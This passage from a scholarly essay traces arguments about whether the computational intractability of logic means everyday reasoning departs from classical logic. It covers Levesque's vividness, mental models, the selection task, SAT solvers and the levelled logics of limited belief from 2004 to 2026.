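Cherniak had a more specific account of one kind of reasoning failure. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* argues that philosophers tacitly assume an idealised memory, whereas a realistic model has at least two parts and keeps beliefs in separate compartments. Searching one compartment is quicker than searching them all, but it misses connections between beliefs stored apart. This would explain why someone fails to conclude that the library is open today, without positing the impossible situation that Levesque's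 logic requires.

Philosophers still use Cherniak's term "minimal rationality". Daniel Hoek's "Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions" is the opening chapter of *Unstructured Content*, a collection edited by van Elswyk, Kirk-Giannini and colleagues. The chapter is one of a group on enriching the possible-worlds approach, which made Hintikka's agents logically omniscient.

### Vividness and diagrams

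Psychologists were more interested in vivid representations than in the logic of belief. Keith Holyoak and Barbara Spellman gave vivid representations a section in their 1993 survey of research on thinking for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. The survey did not test the idea experimentally.

Stenning and Oberlander (1995) gave a more developed theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning*. They argued that diagrams are easy to reason with because they limit abstraction, or how much can be left unspecified. This is close to Levesque's account of vividness, whether or not they took it from him.

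Stenning and Oberlander's main example was the circles that Leonhard Euler used in the eighteenth century to teach syllogisms. To represent "all bakers are cyclists" and "no cyclists are dancers", one draws the bakers' circle inside the cyclists' circle and the dancers' circle apart from both. This drawing already shows that no bakers are dancers. "Some bakers are cyclists" is harder to represent, because overlapping circles also contain a region for bakers who do not cycle, and the sentence leaves open whether there are any. Stenning and Oberlander's version puts a cross in each region that must have someone in it. A region without a cross may be empty, so one diagram can stand for several possibilities.

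That makes their proposal less strict than Levesque's, because a diagram with crosses can leave a little open, in ways the reader can see at a glance, and a vivid knowledge base can't. The milder restriction is more believable as a description of how people reason, since they clearly can remember that some bakers cycle without deciding whether all of them do.

The evidence came from text comprehension and from syllogisms that people solve in their heads. Philip Johnson-Laird had used mental models, small representations of the situations in which the premises are true, to explain how people perform on syllogisms. Stenning and Oberlander showed that the circles and Johnson-Laird's models are equivalent, and that an internal system as specific as the circles accounts for the same data. They also used the structure of working memory to explain why such representations are easy to store. The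 data support a limit on how much a mental representation leaves open, but because the circles and the models are equivalent, the data cannot show that people reason with pictures. The limit could also have some source other than the computational difficulty of reasoning without it.

### Whether intractability counts against logic

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater shared several of Levesque's premises but came to the opposite conclusion, that everyday reasoning is not logical proof at all. They began by noting that everyday inference is nonmonotonic. For example, someone who turns the key expects the car to start, but not if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. Such a default requires a consistency check that can be as hard as any question of entailment, yet drivers form the expectation immediately.

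Levesque had also recognised that unrestricted logic is too slow. The main question is whether a restricted logic could cover everyday reasoning. Chater and Oaksford, in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, could point to the poor record of attempts to formalise everyday knowledge as a reason for doubt. They preferred to explain thought as an adaptation to people's goals and surroundings, often using probability theory.

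Reasoning with probabilities is computationally difficult too. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities, is NP-hard. If intractability were enough to rule out logic, it would also rule out exact probabilistic reasoning. A defender of probabilistic accounts can reply that people only approximate the probabilities, or calculate with a few of them at a time, but Levesque can say the same about logic. The difficulty of formalising everyday knowledge seems to me a better argument against logical accounts than intractability.

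In *Is logicist cognitive science possible?* (1993), Garnham replied that Oaksford and Chater had tied logicism too closely to the version that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended, in which the mind manipulates sentences according to formal rules. He thought an account based on mental models could survive their criticism. Chater and Oaksford answered in the same issue of *Mind and Language* with *Logicism, Mental Models and Everyday Reasoning* (1993), and they later extended their argument explicitly to mental models and heuristic methods. Complexity theory clearly supports the extension to models. To be sure of a conclusion, someone who reasons with models has to establish that no model makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Searching for such a model is the satisfiability problem again, so mental models save effort only if people stop after considering a few of them.

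Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014), in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, drew a different lesson from intractability. When people appear to solve a task that has no efficient solution, the paper takes this as evidence that they are solving a simpler problem. The analysis of the task then has to change, but the new analysis can still use logic. This inference is reasonable if people succeed on hard cases as well as easy ones, but if they have met only easy cases, they may be solving the original problem.

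Isaac and colleagues defended logic against psychological evidence in a similar way. Their main example was the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The classically correct choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose something else, usually D and 3, and the correct choice is only the fourth most common. But when the cards show ages and drinks, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, people almost always choose correctly.

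Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen attributed the difference to how people interpret the task. With the drinking rule, participants only have to check whether anyone is breaking it, because underage drinking remains wrong however many people do it. With the letters and numbers, they may think they have to check whether the rule is true, and may read it as something other than a simple "if". If so, their answers could be logical for the task as they understood it.

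The selection task gives little support to Levesque's claim about human departures from logic. It has only four cards, so a reasoner could quickly consider every possibility, and intractability cannot directly explain people's errors. A fairer test would increase the number of cases and measure how people's speed and accuracy change. Isaac and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because complexity theory predicts how the time a task takes should grow with its size. A change in that growth can reveal that people have switched methods, for example when they count objects in view.

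People can also keep classical logic and still reason quickly if they live in surroundings where the hard cases do not arise. Suppose a school has to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two at once. This problem is NP-complete in general. But if the exams that share pupils form branching chains without loops, a secretary can start with any exam and work outwards, giving each one a different slot from the exam before it. She never has to undo a choice, and she makes no logical error.

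*Formalization, Complexity, and Adaptive Rationality* (1994), a dissertation from the University of Minnesota, argues that many problems the mind has to solve in normal environments are tractable. It also warns against making a problem tractable by confining it to a toy domain. Researchers need to identify the assumptions that make a method fast and check that they hold where people use it. Where those assumptions hold, fast reasoning is not evidence that people depart from classical logic. The argument that everyday reasoning must fall short of classical logic therefore applies only to the problems that remain hard.

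### Restricted languages in use

Doyle published his own criticism three months after his review. In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) took Levesque and Brachman's papers on the tradeoff to advise that a general-purpose system should leave out anything that makes its language slow to reason with in the worst case. They argued that such a system is no longer general-purpose.

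They listed ordinary concepts that the frame systems of the time could not define. In the United States, a legally employable person is someone of working age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant, a definition that requires "or". An unemployed person is one who is not employed, a definition that requires "not". Users had to enter these concepts as primitives, or undefined terms, and the system could not work out by itself where a primitive belongs in the hierarchy.

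Doyle and Patil had seen the effects of such restrictions in a system called NIKL. When researchers rewrote ABEL, a program for diagnosing acid-base and electrolyte disorders, in NIKL's language, the system could classify fewer than a third of the concepts. The restrictions were only partly responsible, because some concepts, such as "cat", have no exact definition in any language, and the figure does not separate the two causes. The restrictions more clearly caused a second problem. The original ABEL had shared several components, including the one that generated English, with a program that explained drug treatments. The NIKL versions of the two programs were incompatible because their developers had worked around the same restrictions in different ways.

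Doyle and Patil also rejected the emphasis on the worst case. They argued that employers tolerate an occasional late answer from their staff, and that a program can interrupt a slow service and carry on without it. They judged an answer by whether it was worth the time it took, whereas Levesque and Brachman had dismissed time limits. They also suggested limiting troublesome constructions instead of banning them. English allows clauses inside clauses, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", but nobody can follow more than three or four levels. A system could similarly accept a small number of short sentences with "or".

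Part of their evidence about speed is weaker than it looks. NIKL needs exponential time in the worst case but was fast in practice, which they explained by the large number of primitives, which leave it little to classify. A richer language would replace many of those primitives with definitions, so the slow cases could recur.

The best answer to Doyle and Patil's main objection is that a restricted language need not express everything a system represents. They acknowledged that many of these systems had a second component for stating facts, typically in full first-order logic. Restricted languages have also proved useful in medicine, the field from which Doyle and Patil took their example. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with more than 300,000 concepts, uses a language with "and" and "some" but without "or" or "not", and programs can classify it in seconds. Many of its concepts are still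 primitives, as Doyle and Patil would have predicted.

A restricted language is harder to defend as an account of how people reason. Anyone can understand "unemployed" or "a citizen or a legal immigrant", so an inability to express such things cannot be what keeps everyday reasoning fast. A limit on how far people follow the consequences is a more plausible explanation.

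## From hard search problems to levels of belief, 1992 to 2026

Other researchers shared Doyle and Patil's objection to the emphasis on worst cases. In 2004, Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* described the field as still divided over it. Some researchers distrusted any departure from classical entailment and regarded all talk of tractability as an "obsession with worst cases". If they were right, the 1988 argument would be much weaker, because people could reason classically and get stuck only on rare questions.

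Calling polynomial methods fast assumes that the exponent is small, and calling exponential methods slow assumes that bad cases come up often. Nebel (1994), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thought that both assumptions hold for most problems that arise naturally. Where they do, faster hardware barely helps with exponential problems. On a machine a million times faster, a method that takes n² steps can handle problems 1,000 times larger in the same time, but a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle only about 20 more items. Nebel also described an exception. Labelling the lines on a sketch map as rivers, roads and shores is NP-hard if a river may begin on a road, but there is a fast method if it may not.

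### Where the hard problems are

Levesque took part in experiments that bear on this objection. Earlier studies had found random logic problems surprisingly easy. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed that the difficulty depends on how the problems are generated. They built sentences from clauses of exactly three literals, choosing the atoms at random and negating each with probability one half. They then ran the Davis-Putnam procedure, which assumes an atom is true or false, simplifies the remaining clauses by unit propagation, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

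The work depended heavily on the ratio of clauses to atoms. With few clauses per atom, many assignments satisfy the sentence and the program soon finds one, while with many clauses, contradictions appear early. The hardest sentences had about 4.3 clauses per atom, the ratio at which roughly half of them are satisfiable. For 50 atoms, a size used in the experiments, that is about 215 clauses.

Both sides of the dispute could use these results. A simple random procedure reliably produces hard problems, so they are not just rare exceptions, but the typical problem becomes much easier away from the critical ratio. The experiments cannot show how hard everyday questions are, because people do not acquire knowledge by choosing literals at random.

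The same three researchers also found a faster way to solve many of the hard problems. Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced GSAT, which starts from a random assignment of true and false to the atoms. It repeatedly changes whichever atom leaves the most clauses true, until every clause is true or it reaches a set number of changes. If it reaches that limit without a solution, it starts again from another random assignment. Gent and Walsh (1993) classified it as randomised hill-climbing. GSAT solved hard random problems about ten times larger than the Davis-Putnam procedure or resolution could handle, and was also quick on structured problems such as colouring graphs and placing queens on a chessboard.

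GSAT can find a satisfying assignment but cannot prove that none exists, so it can show that a conclusion does not follow from a knowledge base, but never that it does. Selman and colleagues suggested recasting some reasoning tasks as searches for a model, an assignment that makes everything in the knowledge base true. Such an assignment is in effect a vivid knowledge base, so GSAT offers a quick way to choose one complete description of the world, with the same risk of choosing the wrong one.

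Proving that no satisfying assignment exists remained slow for random problems. In 2003, one of the best methods needed about 25 days of computing time for a hard random sentence with 700 atoms. Problems from engineering were far easier. Since the late 1990s, programmers have built solvers that record a new clause at each dead end, so that the search does not fail again for the same reason. These solvers routinely handle problems about circuits and software with hundreds of thousands of atoms, including ones that have no satisfying assignment.

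The success of SAT solvers weakens the 1988 argument. If large practical problems often have a structure that makes them easy, everyday questions may have one too, and the intractability of the general problem does not force people to depart from classical logic. But the solvers do not guarantee a quick answer. Their basic steps are resolution steps, so Haken's theorem applies to them, and solvers without special techniques still stall on the pigeonhole clauses. Users usually cannot tell in advance which questions will take too long. If the solver has a time limit, what the system believes again depends on the internal workings of one program.

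### From one kind of explicit belief to many

Levels of belief limit reasoning effort, and each level has a definition that anyone can check, whichever program does the reasoning. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) contrasts this approach with running a classical reasoner until a timeout.

Liu and colleagues introduced levels because they had found a new fault in Levesque's 1984 logic of explicit belief. They give two sets of eight sentences, such as "a is red, or e is red, or f is round", and ask whether it follows that something is both red and round. The sets look almost alike, but the conclusion follows from only one of them, and it is hard to work out which. Because the sentences contain no negation, tautological entailment agrees exactly with classical entailment here. The 1984 logic therefore requires an agent who believes the sentences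 to solve this puzzle, although the same agent cannot work out that the library is open on a Tuesday.

They traced the fault to two different uses of "or". In "either today is not Tuesday or the library is open", it expresses a rule, and applying rules is easy. In "Ann or Bob has the key", it records incomplete knowledge, and using such a sentence may require considering cases. Their logic allows rules freely and rations the cases:

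- At level 0, the agent believes a clause if unit propagation on its explicit beliefs produces that clause or a shorter one contained in it.
- At every level, it also takes certain obvious steps, such as believing "A and B" if it believes A and believes B.
- At level k + 1, it can choose one clause that it explicitly believes and suppose each literal in the clause true in turn. It believes whatever it would believe at level k in every case.

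With these rules, the agent concludes at level 0 that the library is open, but needs level 8 to solve the puzzle about red and round things. Beliefs at any level are classically correct, and each level includes all the beliefs from lower levels. In the propositional case, every classical consequence appears at some level if the question is in a suitable normal form.

The agent also cannot make some familiar inferences. It can believe "p, and q or r" without believing, at the same level, "p and q, or p and r". Liu and colleagues accepted this because unrestricted use of that step would solve the puzzle automatically. An agent can also believe both p and "if p then q" at level 1 but not believe q until level 2, since each belief may have required a different split.

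Klassen and colleagues justified levels more generally, on the grounds that the effort a problem deserves depends on the situation. They also wanted a logic that could represent the difference between easy and hard questions. For example, when a teacher tells a class that the exam will be easy and require only the first five chapters, the students benefit because they learn how much reasoning to expect. An agent that already believes every consequence of its beliefs would learn nothing useful about the effort required.

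### Two examples

The office with two possible key-holders shows how a split works. Let p be "Ann has the key", q "Bob has the key" and r "the office is open". The agent believes "p or q", "not p or r" and "not q or r". None of these is a single literal, so unit propagation cannot start and the agent does not believe r at level 0. At level 1, it can split on p. If p is true, "not p or r" gives r. If p is false, "p or q" gives q, and "not q or r" then gives r. Both cases lead to r, so the agent believes r at level 1.

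Now let p be "it is a weekday", q "it is raining" and r "the shop is open", and suppose the agent has four separate rules, one for each combination of weekday or weekend and rain or no rain. As clauses, they are:

- p or q or r
- p or not q or r
- not p or q or r
- not p or not q or r

One split is not enough to derive r. If p is true, the agent still has "q or r" and "not q or r", and unit propagation cannot simplify either. The same two clauses remain if p is false, and splitting on q fails in the same way. Splitting on r also fails, because unit propagation finds no contradiction when r is false. With two nested splits, first on p and then on q, one rule gives r in each of the four cases, so the conclusion first appears at level 2.

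In the 2004 logic of Liu and colleagues, the agent splits a clause it already believes, so a clause with three literals produces three cases. Lakemeyer and Levesque still split clauses in their 2013 logic, but in *Decidable Reasoning in a Fragment of the Epistemic Situation Calculus* (2014) they let the agent split on any literal. An agent with no information has no clause to split, so it never believes "p or not p" in the 2004 logic, but it believes this at level 1 if it can split on literals. The 2014 logic also covers actions. For example, a robot that knows it is either two or three units from a wall can work out that two steps forward will bring it within one unit of the wall.

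Klassen and colleagues also split on an atom, but they objected to representing everything an agent knows as a set of clauses because they saw no philosophical or psychological motivation for it. In the 2014 logic, an agent that believes "p and q, or r and s" at level 0 must also believe either "p and q" or "r and s" at that level. Klassen and colleagues avoided this by representing each piece of information as a set of partial descriptions of the world. In their logic, as in the others with levels, an agent with contradictory beliefs can eventually derive anything, which Levesque designed his 1984 logic to prevent.

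### What a level costs

For a fixed level, the running time is polynomial because the agent has a limited number of choices to try. Unit propagation takes time proportional to the size of the knowledge base. At level 1, a program can run unit propagation twice for each atom, once with the atom true and once with it false. With 1,000 atoms, that is 2,000 runs. Each further level multiplies the number by up to 2,000, giving up to 4 million runs at level 2 and 8 billion at level 3. Liu and colleagues proved that their own version takes at most (l × n)^(k+1) steps, up to a constant factor, where l is the size of the question, n the size of the knowledge base and k the level.

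The exponent grows with the level, so only low levels can fairly be called tractable. Chen and colleagues showed that this growth is probably unavoidable. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory hold, no method can keep the exponent on the problem's size fixed and confine the level's effect to a separate factor.

They also considered the problem in which the level is part of the question rather than fixed. Limits were supposed to make reasoning easier, but this version is PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder than classical propositional entailment. The difficulty is that the program has to work out the best use of a limited number of splits.

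To see why, suppose the last two clauses of the shop example mention a new atom s instead of q, so that they become "not p or s or r" and "not p or not s or r". Two splits are still enough if the agent starts with p, because it can then split on s when p is true and on q when p is false. If it starts with q, it wastes a split in the cases where only s matters. Chen and colleagues used an example of this form to build problems in which only one order of splitting succeeds. A classical reasoner avoids this difficulty because it has no limit on splits.

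### A working system

Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, implemented these ideas in a program called Limbo. It splits on the value of a term, with one case for each possible value. For example, if Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and he is rich, then Frank or Fred is rich. Limbo derives this at level 1 using separate cases for Frank, Fred and anyone else as the father. The last case contradicts the premise that the father is Frank or Fred.

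The tests used Sudoku and Minesweeper, which are computationally hard in general but often easy for people. The program looked for a square it could settle at level 0 and tried a higher level only when it found none. After settling a square, it added the answer to its knowledge base and started again. The Sudoku tests used eight *New York Times* puzzles at each of three difficulties and 125 puzzles from a list of extremely hard ones called the "Top 1465". The table gives the average number of squares per puzzle.

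| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Top 1465 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given at the start | 38.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Settled at level 0 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Settled at level 1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Settled at level 2 | none | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Settled at levels 3 to 5 | none | none | none | 3.6 |
| Average time | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 4.1 s | 49.5 min |

The program played 1,000 random games of Minesweeper on each of four boards. On an 8 × 8 board with 10 mines, it won 62.0% of games at level 0, 87.3% when it could also use level 1, and 87.8% when level 2 was added. On a 16 × 30 board with 99 mines, it won 1.4%, 37.7% and 39.1%. Level 3 made no difference on any board. The remaining losses may come mostly from positions where a player has to guess.

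Schwering concluded that a few splits are often enough to do well. The results support this for the two games, but the Sudoku counts understate the importance of higher levels, because settling one square at level 2 can make many others easy, and the table counts those under level 0. The match between the newspaper's difficulty ratings and the levels is suggestive evidence about people, but the tests did not measure people's times or errors. Klassen and colleagues had also left comparison with human performance to later work.

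### Levels without case splits

The next versions returned to possible worlds. In *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds*, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2020) allow an atom in a world to be true, false or both. At level 0, the agent believes whatever every world in its set supports. The library inference fails there, as it did in 1984, because the set includes a world in which the library is closed and today both is and is not Tuesday.

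To reach the next level, the agent discards worlds that depend on such a contradiction. In the library example, the worlds in the set that rule out the library being open all make "today is Tuesday" both true and false. After discarding them, the agent believes at level 1 that the library is open. This gives a better account of the impossible situations that Fagin and Halpern had objected to, because those situations now represent conflicts that the agent has not yet done the work to exclude.

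Lakemeyer and Levesque proved that k rounds of discarding worlds correspond exactly to k rounds of resolution, where each round combines all the clauses it can. Levels therefore count these rounds instead of case splits. In the office example, the first round gives "q or r" and the second gives r, so the conclusion appears at level 2 instead of level 1. The shop example stays at level 2. Simple chains of rules, which unit propagation handles at level 0, now require higher levels. A conclusion reached in k rounds can draw on at most 2^k of the original sentences, so a fact followed by a chain of 100 rules requires level 7.

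The main advantage is that the knowledge base can contain any first-order sentence, and every classical consequence appears at some level. For a fixed level, reasoning takes polynomial time if the question and each sentence in the knowledge base are short. The polynomial can still be very large, because each round may roughly square the number of clauses. A knowledge base of 1,000 clauses could grow to a million after one round and a trillion after two. Lakemeyer and Levesque doubted that modern satisfiability solvers would help, because finding that a set of sentences is contradictory does not establish the level at which the agent would notice the contradiction.

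### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

In 2026, Lakemeyer and Levesque's *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* added introspection, the ability to have beliefs about one's own beliefs. At each level, the agent knows what it does and does not believe at that level and below. In the library example, the agent at level 0 knows that it does not yet believe the library is open. But it has no belief about whether it would reach that conclusion at level 1, because finding out would take the extra work.

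Their 2013 logic allowed an agent at level 0 to know what it could work out at level 8, which they now consider much too strong. Under the new restriction, oddly, an agent at level 0 does not even believe "either I believe at level 1 that the library is open, or I do not".

Reasoning remains tractable when the level is fixed and the question is short. The program starts with the innermost claim about belief, checks whether it holds, and replaces it with "true" or "false". If the claim concerns a higher level and the agent cannot yet settle it, the program instead replaces it with a new atom that could be true or false. It repeats this until no claims about belief remain, then answers the resulting question in the usual way.

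Lakemeyer and Levesque proved that assuming the agent's beliefs are consistent makes reasoning intractable. If the knowledge base entails a sentence, a consistent agent will never come to believe the sentence's negation, and under this assumption the agent already knows this at level 0. Asking it whether it could ever believe the negation would therefore reveal whether the sentence follows classically, which is a co-NP-complete question.

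The logic covers only propositional beliefs. Lakemeyer and Levesque leave open how to extend it to first-order logic, where an agent might believe that someone has a property without knowing who, and whether reasoning would stay tractable. The knowledge base also cannot mention the agent's own beliefs. This excludes a familiar kind of reasoning that Klassen and colleagues had wanted to capture, in which someone concludes that they have no older brother because it would be obvious to them if they had one.

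None of these logics determines how much effort an agent should make. Klassen and colleagues assumed that a separate mechanism would choose the level, and Schwering's program tried each level in turn up to a maximum. In a 2021 paper on common sense, Brachman and Levesque asked when an agent should stop reasoning and act. The 2026 logic shows why this is difficult, since an agent cannot generally tell at one level whether the next would give it an answer. It has to rely on something else, such as what is at stake or how similar questions turned out before.

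### Whether P equals NP

The propositional part of the 1988 argument still depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which nobody had proved or refuted by late November 2026.

Even a proof that P equals NP might make little practical difference. It would show that some method decides propositional entailment in polynomial time, but the exponent could be enormous. A method that took n^100 steps would need 10^200 steps for 100 atoms, far more than the roughly 10^30 rows of the truth table. People would still need another way to answer everyday questions quickly.

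A usable method with a small exponent would threaten the argument much more, because it would remove the reason to think that propositional reasoning is inherently slow. Entailment in first-order logic would still be undecidable, by Church's theorem. Each level of the 2020 logic is decidable, and every consequence appears at some level. This is compatible with Church's theorem because no procedure can calculate in advance, for every question, how many levels to search before concluding that the answer is no.
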